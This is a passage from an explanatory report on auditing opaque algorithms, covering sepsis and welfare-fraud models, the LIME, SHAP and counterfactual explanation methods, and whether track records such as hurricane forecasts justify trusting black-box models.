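The new version did better at every site, although its trees are harder to read than the old formula. Staff would still have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who will develop sepsis within 12 hours. The score needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37 across sites, so a hospital that copied another's cut-off could miss many patients or overwhelm its staff with alerts.

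These results leave out patients who met the criteria for sepsis in their first hour, before a blood count was available. At the University of Michigan, these patients made up 30% of sepsis cases. All four health systems had also adjusted the new version to their own patients, so the study doesn't show how well it works without that adjustment.

According to Epic, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version in August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

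### Rotterdam: the model without the outcomes

The journalists who examined Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model, by contrast, had the model but didn't know which people in its training data had broken the rules.

The journalists sent more than 100 freedom-of-information requests in a dozen countries, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023). Of the dozens of cities they contacted, only Rotterdam was willing to share its code. It handed over the model file after a year of negotiations, according to The Markup's *It takes a small miracle to learn basic facts about government algorithms* (2023). The city had refused to release the training data for privacy reasons, but mistakenly left it in the source code of some charts.

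Lighthouse Reports scored copies of the data with only one feature changed, and also compared the scores of real people, such as parents and non-parents.

Among real people, parents were over-represented in the high-risk group by a factor of almost 1.7. When the journalists changed only parenthood, the factor for people with one child was 1.09. Most of the gap therefore came from other features that often go with having children, such as having been in a relationship.

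Women scored about 0.01 higher than men on a scale from 0 to 1, but changing only the recorded gender made a difference of almost 0.02. Other features had offset part of this effect. An auditor could not have worked this out from just a list of the people the model flagged.

The journalists got these results by changing inputs and recording scores, without having to interpret the 500 trees. Unlimited queries would have allowed the same tests, provided the journalists had realistic profiles of people to submit. This supports Cen and Alur's case for queries.

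Other findings required access to the training data. Age had more influence on the score than any other feature, but only 52 people in the data were under 27. A representative sample would have included about 880. An auditor could find that young people got high scores by querying the model, but not that so few of them were in the training data.

Without the outcomes, the journalists couldn't check whether the model wrongly flagged women more often than men, or whether higher scores for some groups reflected more rule-breaking. Some of the altered records may have described unlikely people, such as someone over 60 with a young child. Rotterdam accepted the overall findings and said its own tests had led to similar conclusions.

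In a later investigation, Lighthouse Reports did get information about outcomes. Amsterdam had built an additive model with 15 features to select welfare applications for investigation. The city couldn't legally share individual records, so it ran the journalists' tests itself and gave them the totals.

Among applicants who did not need investigating, the original model flagged 44% of non-Dutch people and 26% of Dutch people. But among the people it flagged, it was wrong about 33% of the non-Dutch and 40% of the Dutch. It looks biased against non-Dutch applicants by the first measure and against Dutch applicants by the second. An auditor with outcome data can calculate both error rates, but someone still has to decide which matters more.

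Amsterdam adjusted the training data to reduce the bias against people with a migration background. In a live pilot in 2023, the new model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and the city abandoned it. An audit limited to the earlier test data would have missed this reversal.

The journalists also had to trust the totals, because they couldn't check them against the records. Amsterdam could not fully reproduce some of its own results, including its split of the data into training and test sets.

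### Data that auditors need and don't get

In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) simulated audits in which they knew the right answer to find out how much poor data can distort an audit. They trained one model on data about 25,835 people released on parole in Georgia and another on data about 221,702 low-income New Yorkers. They measured gaps between racial groups using good data, then repeated the audits with worse data.

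| What the auditor receives | Effect on the audit |
|---|---|
| Totals for each group, with random noise added for privacy | Usually accurate, unless the sample is small and the noise heavy |
| 1,000 individual records | A true gap of 7 percentage points appears to favour the wrong group in over 10% of samples |
| 500 individual records | The same mistake occurs in 25% of samples |
| Records without an important feature | A large gap looks smaller or disappears |
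| Artificial records that imitate the real ones | Gaps look too small, and one method shows almost no gap whatever the truth |

Artificial records were highly misleading in these tests, though they may seem a good compromise between privacy and openness. Totals with added noise protected privacy and still let auditors measure gaps between groups accurately. An organisation that refuses to release even totals therefore has a weak privacy argument. But totals don't let auditors investigate causes or compare groups that the organisation didn't count separately.

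Even totals can provide legal evidence. In 2021, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights used them to compare how a fraud model for childcare benefits had treated men and women. The comparison served as evidence of indirect discrimination in proceedings against the government.

Other auditors got less information. Zaccour and colleagues report that the Dutch government refused a technical audit of SyRI, another system for detecting welfare fraud. The UK government stopped using a biased immigration algorithm in 2020 after a legal challenge, but never released further information about it.

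Auditors who can't query a model sometimes build a copy. The French campaign group La Quadrature du Net did this with a fraud model used by the family benefits agency. In simulations, copies gave reliable results if the auditor knew the type of model and its settings and had enough good data. Auditing a copy of a parole model took about 160% more records than auditing the original. If the auditor's information about the model is wrong, the copy may behave quite differently from the original.

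### Obstacles inside organisations

Organisations that want to cooperate may have little documentation to give auditors. *Can AI be Auditable?* reports that developers often regard documentation as optional and too time-consuming, especially when they work on several projects at once. Gaps in logs also make individual decisions hard to trace. Other organisations cite trade secrets to keep auditors out.

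Auditors also have little legal protection if a company sues them over their access to information. According to Zaccour and colleagues, the research group AlgorithmWatch stopped investigating Instagram's algorithms because of pressure from Meta, which owns Instagram. Auditors who also work as consultants have a conflict of interest, since they could lose a client over a harsh report. A company's own audit team is even less independent, and outsiders rarely see its results. An audited party may also behave differently during an audit.

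Some of these obstacles have known solutions. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors could run their tests on a company's servers without being able to copy the weights. They could also work on the company's premises, as more than 300 International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors do at nuclear sites. Financial auditors already sign confidentiality agreements, and the law can require them to avoid conflicts of interest. These measures make it harder for a company to justify refusing access on grounds of secrecy, but they don't help when nobody kept the records an auditor needs.

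An audit can be necessary even when the rule is simple. From 2012 to 2023, the Dutch student finance agency DUO used three factors to decide which students' grants to check: type of education, age and distance from their parents' home. None of these refers to ethnic origin. But when DUO gave outside auditors its data and documents, they found that the rule indirectly discriminated against students with a non-European migration background, according to *Can AI be Auditable?*. The auditors could not have established this from the three factors alone, because they also needed to know which students the rule had selected. The government apologised in 2024 and announced €61 million in compensation, with refunds for more than 10,000 students.

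## Do explanations added afterwards show how the model decided?

The lender could keep its neural network and use a second program to explain each refusal. A post-hoc explanation is one that a separate method computes after the model has produced its output. It is faithful to the extent that it matches what caused the output. An explanation can be easy to read and still be unfaithful, and a refused applicant would have no way to tell.

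Three methods are especially well known. LIME describes how a model treats applications similar to the applicant's, SHAP divides the estimated risk among the features, and a counterfactual explanation gives a change that would have led to approval.

### LIME: a simple substitute near one applicant

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which fits a short linear formula to a model's behaviour around a single case. To explain the refusal of the applicant with a debt ratio of 45, one missed payment and an income of 30, a LIME program would take these steps:

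1. Make several thousand copies of the application with random changes to the features.
2. Run the network on each copy and record its output.
3. Give each copy a weight of exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the real application and σ is a width that the user chooses. A copy at distance σ counts 37% as much as an identical one, and a copy at twice that distance 2%.
4. Fit a linear formula with only a few features to the recorded outputs, with heavier copies counting more.

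The coefficients of this formula are the explanation. For text, the program removes words instead of changing numbers, and for images it greys out patches. LIME needs only queries, so it works on any model.

LIME's result depends on how widely the copies are spread. In the lender's second model, a missed payment adds 0.9 to the log-odds only when the debt ratio is above 40. If all the copies have ratios between 41 and 49, LIME gives missed payments a coefficient of 0.9. If the copies are spread evenly from 25 to 65 and weighted equally, only 62.5% of them are above 40, and the coefficient drops to about 0.56. The 0.9 is right for the applicant today, but nobody could tell from it that the missed payment would stop counting once the ratio fell to 40.

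Because the copies are random, a second run can also produce different coefficients. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns that this uncertainty can cast doubt on both the explanation and the model. Ribeiro and colleagues accept that there may be no faithful linear formula if the model is highly nonlinear near the applicant, but the program can report how well its formula fits the copies.

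In an easier test, Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to readable models that used at most ten words for any prediction. LIME found more than 90% of the words the models used.

### SHAP: dividing a risk among features

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proposed SHAP, a method that accounts for the whole difference between a model's average output and its output for one person. SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain among the players who produced it.

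Suppose the average risk is 10%. The estimate is 15% if only an applicant's debts are known, 14% if only the missed payments are known, and 30% if both are known. SHAP has to divide the extra 20 percentage points between the two features, but each feature's contribution depends on which is added first.

| Order | Debts add | Missed payments add |
|---|---|---|
| Debts first | 15 − 10 = 5 | 30 − 15 = 15 |
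| Missed payments first | 30 − 14 = 16 | 14 − 10 = 4 |
| Average of the two orders | 10.5 | 9.5 |

The shares are therefore 10.5 and 9.5 points. On their own, debts add only 5 points and missed payments only 4. The other 11 of the 20 points arise only when the two occur together. SHAP splits those 11 points equally between the two features, but a reader can't see this from the final shares.

This can matter to the applicant. Imagine a second model that estimates the risk at 20.5% for debts alone, 19.5% for missed payments alone and 30% for both. The SHAP shares are again 10.5 and 9.5, although this model has no interaction between the two factors. If having no missed payments gives the same estimate as leaving them unknown, then without the missed payments the first model would estimate the applicant's risk at 15% and the second at 20.5%. With a cut-off of 20%, the applicant would get the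 loan under the first model but not the second, though SHAP gave the same two numbers for both refusals.

With M features, the share of feature i is the sum, over every group S of the other features, of

|S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M! × (output with S and i known − output with only S known)

Here |S| is the number of features in the group. The fraction is the proportion of all possible orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. The number of groups grows so quickly with M that programs usually estimate the sum from a sample.

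Lundberg and Lee showed that Shapley values are the only way to divide a model's output among its features that meets three conditions. The shares must add up to the output, a missing feature must get nothing, and a feature's share must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination of features. These conditions make the division consistent, but not necessarily useful for every question about the model.

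The program also needs a way to handle unknown values, since most models can't run with blanks. A common shortcut is to fill the blanks with other people's values, as if the features were independent. If the model uses debts, income and the debt ratio, this creates applicants whose ratio doesn't match their debts and income. The shares then depend partly on the model's outputs for these impossible applicants.

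### Counterfactuals: the smallest change that flips the decision

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, suggested telling people what would have changed the result. In their example, a lender refuses a loan to an applicant who earns £30,000 and tells them that £45,000 would have been enough. This gives the applicant something to act on but does not explain how the model works internally.

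To find such a statement, a program keeps the model f fixed and searches for an altered application x′ with the lowest value of

λ × (f(x′) − target)² + distance between x and x′

The first term penalizes missing the desired output, and the second penalizes large changes. The program increases λ until the output is close enough to the target. Wachter and colleagues measure distance by dividing the change in each feature by that feature's typical spread among past cases and adding up the results. This tends to produce advice to change only one or two features.

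The refused applicant needs to lower the scorecard's log-odds from −0.9 to −1.39, which corresponds to the 20% cut-off. Either reducing the debt ratio from 45 to 32.8 or raising income from 30 to 54.3 with the ratio unchanged would do this. If the typical spread is 10 for the ratio and 15 for income, the distances are 1.22 and 1.62, so the program recommends paying off debt. If the spread for income is 25 instead, the second distance falls to 0.97 and the program recommends earning more, even though the applicant and the scorecard are the same.

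The figure of 54,300 euros is also too high, because it does not account for the link between income and the debt ratio. Wachter and colleagues deliberately leave out such links, since accurate models of cause and effect are hard to build and to explain. They add that treating features separately suits applicants who are checking their data for mistakes.

Wachter and colleagues tested their counterfactual method on a network that predicted law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam. With a crude distance measure, the method produced counterfactuals with an earlier grade average of 8.4 for one student and −1.6 for another. Adjusting the measure for the spread of each variable removed these absurd values. The counterfactuals for two Black students then changed their race to white, which showed that the network used race. Those for white students left race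 unchanged, although the same network had scored them, so a counterfactual that doesn't mention race is not evidence that race didn't affect the prediction.

### Why methods disagree

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had seen explanation methods disagree about the same prediction. One described a loan refusal in which a bankruptcy counted towards refusal according to one explanation and against it according to another.

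Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, on four datasets. For a neural network trained on COMPAS data with seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the features in roughly opposite orders. The methods disagreed more on a German credit dataset with 20 features. For a model that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs put fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words in the same position. LIME and SHAP agreed closely on images when both used the same large regions, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 means identical rankings).

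Explanation methods can disagree without either being wrong. Suppose the average applicant has a debt ratio of 30, 0.2 missed payments and an income of 56. For a linear model, SHAP multiplies each coefficient by the applicant's difference from the average, assuming the features are independent. The scorecard's SHAP values on the log-odds scale are then 0.60 for the debt ratio, 0.72 for the missed payment and 0.52 for income. A method based on slopes gives income a value of −0.02. Both are right, because the slope shows that earning more would lower this applicant's risk, and the SHAP value shows that earning less than average has raised it.

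Users who don't know which question a method answers may choose between explanations for poor reasons. Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned a method's theory or how recent it was, and another third concerned whether the explanation matched their intuition. If a model relies on something unexpected, choosing by intuition favours the explanation that leaves it out. Of the 14 participants who had seen explanations conflict at work, seven relied on personal rules of thumb, five described no way to resolve the conflict, and only two suggested measuring faithfulness.

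### What a feature's share can't reveal

An applicant may want to know whether a higher income would reduce the estimated risk. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that SHAP can be no better than guessing at such questions. The same is true of Integrated Gradients, which adds up a model's slopes along a path from a reference case to the actual one. The result applies to any method that meets two conditions: the shares it assigns to features add up to the difference between the model's output and a reference output, and it explains each feature separately when the model is purely additive.

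The proof assumes that the feature can vary around the applicant's value and that some of the comparison cases lie outside that range. It also assumes that the model belongs to a family flexible enough to take one shape near the applicant and an unrelated shape further away. Neural networks of reasonable size normally meet this second condition, but linear models don't.

A model with income as its only feature shows why the result holds. Suppose the applicant's estimated risk is 30% and the average is 10%. The shares have to add up to the difference, so income's share must be 20 points. It is 20 points whether the estimated risk rises or falls with income around the applicant's level, as long as the average stays at 10%. The applicant therefore can't tell from the share whether a raise would lower the estimated risk.

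The theorem concerns the worst case among all the models a network could represent, so the methods might work better on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues checked this on five tables and three sets of images, training ten networks on each. They varied one feature at a time and tested whether the share a method gave that feature predicted the direction or size of the change in output. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were about as accurate as guessing in almost every test. LIME and simple slopes, which the theorem doesn't cover, sometimes did much better on tables, but on images every method was close to guessing.

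Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing the model directly. A lender that wants to know whether a raise would help an applicant can run the network with 20 different incomes and compare the results. Harder questions need more runs. In one of their examples, checking whether a fairly smooth model responds to small changes in ten features takes about 20,000 runs, which a small network can complete quickly.

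Correlated features create another problem. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of such features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Suppose debt ratio and credit card balance rise and fall together, and two equally accurate models each rely mainly on a different one. A ranking that is faithful to both models must change when the lender switches between them. A lender that retrains its model every month could therefore give the same applicant a different main reason each time, even if the decision never changed. Keeping the ranking fixed would make it wrong about one of the models, and leaving the two features unranked would make it incomplete.

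### A test with known equations

Researchers rarely know the correct explanation of a prediction, so they have little to compare a method's answer with. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, built such a comparison from the Lorenz-63 system, a simplified model of heated fluid in which small differences can grow quickly:

dx/dt = 10 × (y − x)

dy/dt = x × (28 − z) − y

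dz/dt = x × y − (8/3) × z

They trained a network to forecast x, y and z a short time ahead, and its forecasts were almost perfect. They used the equations to calculate how much each starting value really affects each later value. They did this in three ways to match three families of explanation methods. One family measures slopes, another multiplies slopes by the input values, and the third, which includes SHAP and Integrated Gradients, measures contributions relative to a chosen reference case.

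| Comparison | Same family's reference | Another family's reference |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on the direction of an effect | 90–100% | 65–76% |
| Correlation between sizes of effects | 0.86–0.99 | 0.19–0.33 |

The correlations in the second row leave out one method that did worse than the rest of its family. The others reproduced the sizes of effects well for the question they were designed to answer and poorly for a different one. This supports the view that much of the disagreement Krishna and colleagues found comes from methods answering different questions.

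For most methods, explanations matched the system's equations worst in its calm regions, where the network's forecasts were best. Errors hardly grow there, so a network can forecast well even if it has learned the wrong relationships. The mismatch may therefore come from the network rather than the explanation methods, because the explanations were compared with the equations and not with what the network had learned.

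The test had only three inputs and didn't include LIME or counterfactuals. Lenders also have no equations for why people default, so they can't run the same check on a credit model.

### Do explanations help the people who use them?

Even a faithful explanation may not improve decisions. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear model. Some saw the model's coefficients, and others saw only its predictions. The model used either two features or eight, but both versions gave the same rounded predictions for ordinary apartments.

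People who saw the two-feature formula were best at predicting what the model would do. They didn't follow its predictions more closely than people who saw an eight-feature black box, although following them would have made their estimates more accurate.

The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it gave far too high a price for an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. In the first two experiments, people who could see the coefficients corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. Too much information seems to have distracted them from the odd layout, because the difference essentially disappeared when a note pointed out that the apartment was unusual. In another experiment, people made their own estimate before they saw the model, and those shown the coefficients corrected the model's mistakes better than their counterparts in the earlier experiments. A lender could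 copy this by having loan officers judge an application before they see the score.

These participants saw an exact formula, so the results don't measure the effect of LIME or SHAP. They do show that predicting a model's output and catching its errors are separate skills.

*Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (2022) tested post-hoc explanations by asking people which properties of a picture a model relied on. Among the 192 people in the analysis, those given a simple baseline method were right 80.8% of the time, compared with 84.5% for a newer method called INN and 32.2% for concept-based explanations. INN made people better at judging whether the model used colour (82% against 59%) but worse at judging whether it used the background (79% against 96%). An explanation method can therefore reveal one fault while making another harder to find.

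Some people struggle even to understand the display. *CoAX* (2026) reports an experiment on whether information about features helps people predict an AI's decisions. The researchers excluded 165 participants, about a third of the total, who failed a simple comprehension check, leaving 335. Lenders don't test applicants this way before giving them an explanation, so the results may overstate how well the public would do.

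The choice of task can also limit what an experiment shows. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people made a decision, saw an AI's suggestion with an explanation, and then decided again. In a preliminary test, people had solved slightly under 70% of the cases and simple models more than 95%, so the researchers weakened the AI to match human accuracy. When a model is right 95% of the time, users would usually do best to accept its answer, and an explanation would have to help them find the rare exceptions.

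Many studies measure trust instead of decisions. *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (2025), a meta-analysis of 90 studies, cautions that explanations may increase trust in some contexts but not all. More trust isn't necessarily better, since a good explanation of a bad model should reduce trust.

### Where an approximate explanation is good enough

The evidence for explanations added afterwards is strongest in debugging. Ribeiro and colleagues trained an image model to tell wolves from huskies, using only wolf photos with snow and husky photos without it. They showed its predictions on ten pictures to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Ten students trusted the model at first, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After seeing LIME explanations, only three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The fault was deliberate and easy to see, and some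 of the change may have come from looking at the same pictures a second time.

A more realistic case involved a model that sorted online posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy. LIME showed that it relied on words from message headers, such as "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training examples, almost all of them about atheism. On religious and atheist web pages, it was right only 57% of the time. A version trained without many of the misleading words scored 89% on the original posts and 69% on the web pages. People without machine-learning expertise could usually tell from explanations which version was better, though choosing by accuracy on the original posts would have led them to the wrong one.

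The same approach can expose a data leak, in which a feature reveals the answer during training but won't help in real use. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a medical dataset in which the patient's ID number strongly predicted the diagnosis. An engineer who finds the ID number in an explanation can remove it, retrain the model and measure the difference. If the explanation was wrong, the engineer has lost some time, but no patient has been harmed.

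*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) treats explanations as practical signals to use alongside other tests. It also proposes training networks so that explanation methods agree more often. That would spare engineers some confusion, but two methods can agree and both be wrong.

Lenders can also reasonably use explanations to tell applicants what to change, provided the explanations are counterfactuals. The lender can run the altered application through the model to confirm that the model would approve it. This check is far stronger than any available for a SHAP share. The applicant must still be able to follow the advice, and it may stop working when the lender retrains its model, so someone who spends a year paying off debt could be refused again.

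The evidence doesn't support using feature shares to prove how a model reached a decision or that it ignored race or sex. Krishna and colleagues cite research showing that LIME and SHAP explanations can be manipulated, so an operator who wanted to conceal a model's behavior could produce harmless-looking ones. Wachter and colleagues expect large statistical comparisons to uncover systematic bias better than individual explanations do. A readable model is safer if the lender must show exactly how it reached each decision. An auditor who can run LIME or SHAP can also query the model with paired test applications, which check for bias more directly.

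## Can a good track record make up for an opaque forecast?

Researchers tested Epic's first sepsis model by comparing its scores with patients' outcomes, and found that it predicted poorly without needing to know its formula. If the scores had been highly accurate, the same comparison might have justified using the model, even though no doctor could explain an alert. A lender could defend its neural network the same way, and US hurricane forecasters already rely on a model they can't explain.

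### Results before theory

Medicine has many precedents for relying on a track record without an explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for decades although its mechanism is still uncertain. Plausible theories have also misled them. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to smaller operations because they believed that removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed that this was false.

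On this view, a hospital that chooses a readable model over a more accurate black box may harm patients through missed diagnoses and needless tests. The hospital should instead ask for careful validation of the model, and use it only for the task on which it was validated. Critics reply that patients' health depends on what doctors do with a prediction, so a less accurate model that doctors understand could still leave patients better off.

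The philosopher Durán defends a general version of the argument, called computational reliabilism. Doboszewski and Elder quote a definition by which researchers may believe an AI system's results if its algorithm is a reliable process, one that gives trustworthy results most of the time. In *Beyond transparency*, Durán contrasts this approach with justifying a result by showing how an algorithm's functions and variables produced it.

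Paul Humphreys, who gave the 2009 definition of opacity, objects that a high success rate isn't enough. Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, illustrates the objection with face-recognition software that almost always identifies the right suspect but once picks an innocent person. That mistake barely changes the success rate, but Humphreys thinks it can be serious enough that people should stop regarding the software as reliable.

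Durán answers that such errors occur when another ground for trusting the algorithm, such as a formal check of its code, is missing, incorrect or inadequate. This makes the position easier to defend but more demanding, because a user now has to know how the algorithm was built and checked, and can't learn that from a list of its successes and failures.

### How many forecasts does it take?

Suppose a forecaster often states a 10% chance of an event that really happens in 15% of such cases. An observer wants an 80% chance of detecting this, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. The number of resolved forecasts (those with a known outcome) that the observer needs is

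((1.96 × √(0.10 × 0.90) + 0.84 × √(0.15 × 0.85)) / 0.05)² ≈ 315

The table shows how long it would take to collect enough forecasts of 10%.

| True rate | Forecasts needed | At one a day | At one a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | about 1,850 | 5 years | 1,850 years |
| 15% | about 315 | 10 months | 315 years |
| 20% | about 85 | 3 months | 85 years |

A weather service can test its 10% rain forecasts within a few years, even if it issues them on only some days. An economist who states a 10% risk of recession every January can't collect enough results in a lifetime to test those forecasts. Forecasting rain for 50 towns doesn't make the test 50 times faster, because the same weather system may bring rain to all of them.

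Rare but serious errors are just as hard to rule out. By the reasoning used for the auditor's 3,000 test applications, face-recognition software that has identified 1,000 suspects without a mistake could still pick the wrong person about 300 times in 100,000 cases.

Even a forecaster whose stated probabilities are all correct may be of little use. If it rains on 10% of days, someone who says "10%" every day is perfectly calibrated but never helps anyone decide when to take an umbrella. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, takes this into account. It is the average of

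(forecast − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A lower score is better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. The forecaster who always says 10% scores 0.09. A second forecaster says 40% on a fifth of days and 2.5% on the rest, and is also right about both rates. This forecaster scores 0.0675.

### When conditions change

The European rocket Ariane 5 used software modules from Ariane 4, where they had worked properly. About 37 seconds after launch, Ariane 5 broke up and destroyed itself. The software had tried to store the rocket's horizontal velocity in a format that can't hold numbers above 32,767, and Ariane 5's flight produced a larger one. Durán uses the case as an example of a rare but serious error, and it also shows that software with a good record on one rocket may fail on another.

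Machine-learning models can fail in the same way. Buijsman (2023), in *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?*, describes an image model that recognised vehicles perfectly in their usual positions. When researchers rotated the vehicles, the model got 97% of the possible poses wrong, for instance by classifying an overturned school bus as a snowplough. Models that predicted product demand worked well until the covid-19 pandemic, when people bought far more hand gel and face masks. Fraud detectors failed too, because buying garden equipment on impulse was no longer suspicious.

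Buijsman concludes that no useful model is reliable for every possible input, so people should measure a model's reliability on inputs similar to the one in front of them. This is sensible, but it leaves fewer past cases to count. A forecaster might have 3,000 resolved forecasts, of which only 40 come from conditions like today's. If all 40 gave a probability of 10%, the test above would reliably detect an error only if the true rate were about 25% or more.

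It can also be hard to tell which conditions are similar. Doboszewski and Elder describe a neural network that used a single galaxy to estimate the density of matter in a simulated universe to within about 10%. Networks trained on one set of simulations failed on another, and because they were opaque, researchers couldn't easily find out why.

Doboszewski and Elder would still trust an opaque method under certain conditions. Its training data must cover a wide range of realistic possibilities. Its users must keep track of biases that their choices introduce, and must first test the method on problems that other methods have solved. If they then use it on a new kind of problem, its results should agree with those of independent methods. Where such checks exist, Doboszewski and Elder see little need to make the method explainable.

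### Hurricanes

Hurricane forecasting meets most of these conditions. Everyone can see within days where a storm went, and forecasters can compare several independent models. The older physics-based models solve equations for how heat, moisture and wind move through the atmosphere. Google DeepMind's model is a neural network trained on past weather, and it forecasts without solving those equations.

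According to NDTV's *Google DeepMind AI Can Predict Hurricanes Days Earlier Than Current Systems*, the DeepMind model forecasts the strength of storms from less detailed weather data than traditional systems use, and researchers can't yet fully explain why it works so well. In KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026), the meteorologist Michael Lowry calls such models a black box because forecasters don't know why the models are right or wrong. Brian McNoldy, a hurricane researcher at the University of Miami, says this makes forecasters a little uncomfortable.

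Forecasters use DeepMind's hurricane model because of its results. Jacobs (2025), in *Google's AI weather model is outperforming US supercomputer forecasts this hurricane season*, reports McNoldy's preliminary comparison of forecasts for 13 named Atlantic storms in 2025. Five days ahead, DeepMind's model misplaced storms by an average of 165 nautical miles, against 360 for the GFS, the main US physics-based model. The comparison left out the European model, long the benchmark for this kind of forecast. But according to Freedman (2025), in *The best hurricane forecasts of 2025 came from an AI model*, James Franklin, a former branch chief at the US National Hurricane Center, found that DeepMind's model beat all the other computer models that season on both path and strength.

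The number of storms matters more than the number of forecasts, because forecasts for the same storm tend to share the same mistakes. If two models were equally good, there would be only about a 2% chance that one of them would beat the other on at least 11 of 13 storms. A whole season, unlike a single storm, can therefore be good evidence that a model is better. Wallace Hogsett of the Hurricane Center similarly says in Freedman's article that results across a whole season matter more than success with any particular storm.

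A model's good record in predicting one quantity is also weak evidence that it will predict another well. The research scientist Kate Musgrave says in KIOS's *As the 2025 Atlantic hurricane season ends* (2025) that earlier AI models predicted storms' paths well but not their strength. She attributes the Google model's success in predicting strength to added data on how past hurricanes developed.

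The model continued to do well in 2026. Michael Brennan, the Hurricane Center's director, said in KSL's *Why the National Hurricane Center bet big on AI to forecast Isaias* that it had been accurate about the strength of many Pacific storms that season. DeepMind reported in an August paper that the model's three-day forecasts were on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts, according to The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026).

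In October, AI and physics-based models disagreed about the storm that became Hurricane Isaias. The physics-based models generally predicted a weaker storm on a different track, according to KSL. The Hurricane Center followed DeepMind's model and forecast a Category 2 hurricane from its first advisory. Brennan explained the choice by citing the AI models' performance so far and their consistency from one run to the next. Isaias came ashore in the Florida Panhandle as a Category 2 hurricane, as the center had forecast. Conventional models had first pointed towards Louisiana.

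This was a harder test of reliabilism than an ordinary storm because the independent methods disagreed. Forecasters had to decide whether the AI model's record outweighed the disagreement without knowing why it predicted a different track, and this time they were right. But Dan Brown of the Hurricane Center told the Straits Times that individual models can "wildly flip" between runs, so specialists still decide which ones to trust and how to combine them.

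Record-breaking weather is an even harder test, because a model's training data contains nothing quite like it. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues compared several AI models with the European centre's physics-based model on record-breaking heat, cold and wind. The physics-based model made smaller errors. The AI models predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme they were, and their errors were larger when the weather broke the old record by a wider margin.

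Another experiment from 2025 shows how an ordinary track record can hide this weakness. Sun and colleagues trained versions of the AI model FourCastNet on data with and without the strongest tropical cyclones (Categories 3 to 5). The versions were about equally accurate on global weather, but the one trained without these storms couldn't accurately forecast Category 5 storms. When they removed strong storms from only one ocean basin, the model still had some skill at forecasting them there, apparently because it had learned from storms elsewhere.

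These experiments used older models than the one forecasters relied on for Isaias. In 2025, DeepMind's model correctly predicted that Hurricane Melissa would reach Category 5, but earlier storms had also been that strong, so its success doesn't show how it would handle a storm stronger than any on record.

### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends had less transparent inputs and a worse outcome. Starting in 2008, Google used the frequency of certain searches to estimate how many Americans were visiting doctors with flu-like illness. The estimates came out sooner than official figures and at first matched them closely.

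In the 2012–13 season, Google's flu estimate reached about twice the official figure. Lazer and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2014 that the estimates had been too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. Official data that was three weeks old predicted current flu levels better than Google's estimates did.

Outsiders could measure these errors but couldn't find their cause, because Google hadn't published the 45 search terms it used. News about flu may have led healthy people to search for symptoms. Google had also changed its search engine to suggest related terms, which may have increased some searches without any rise in illness. With the list of terms, researchers could have checked which ones had become more common. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

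DeepMind's hurricane model is just as opaque, but forecasters have other models to fall back on and can see its mistakes within days. Flu researchers could also compare estimates with official figures, which showed that the estimates were wrong but not how to fix them.

### Language models that forecast events

Many forecasts, such as whether a government will fall, depend on news that doesn't fit neatly into a table. Language models can now make such forecasts. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, describe a system from the investment firm Bridgewater that works as follows:

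1. Several AI agents research the same question independently. Each searches for news, uses what it finds to choose its next search, and ends with a probability.
2. A supervisor agent compares their reasoning and runs more searches to resolve disagreements.
3. The supervisor produces a single probability.
4. A statistical formula adjusts this probability.

On the benchmark ForecastBench, the system did about as well as superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. On 1,610 harder questions from a prediction market, where people bet on events and the prices imply probabilities, it did slightly worse than the market. Its forecasts combined with the market's did better than the market alone.

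The system's written arguments only partly explain its final probability. Single runs are unstable because an agent may miss an important fact or start from the wrong base rate, so the system makes several forecasts, and each argument supports only one of them. Language models also give probabilities too close to 50%, such as 60% when 85% would be right. The last step corrects this by moving probabilities away from 50%. A simple version would square the odds, which turns 60% into 69% and 90% into 99%. The final probability may then differ from every number the agents argued for.

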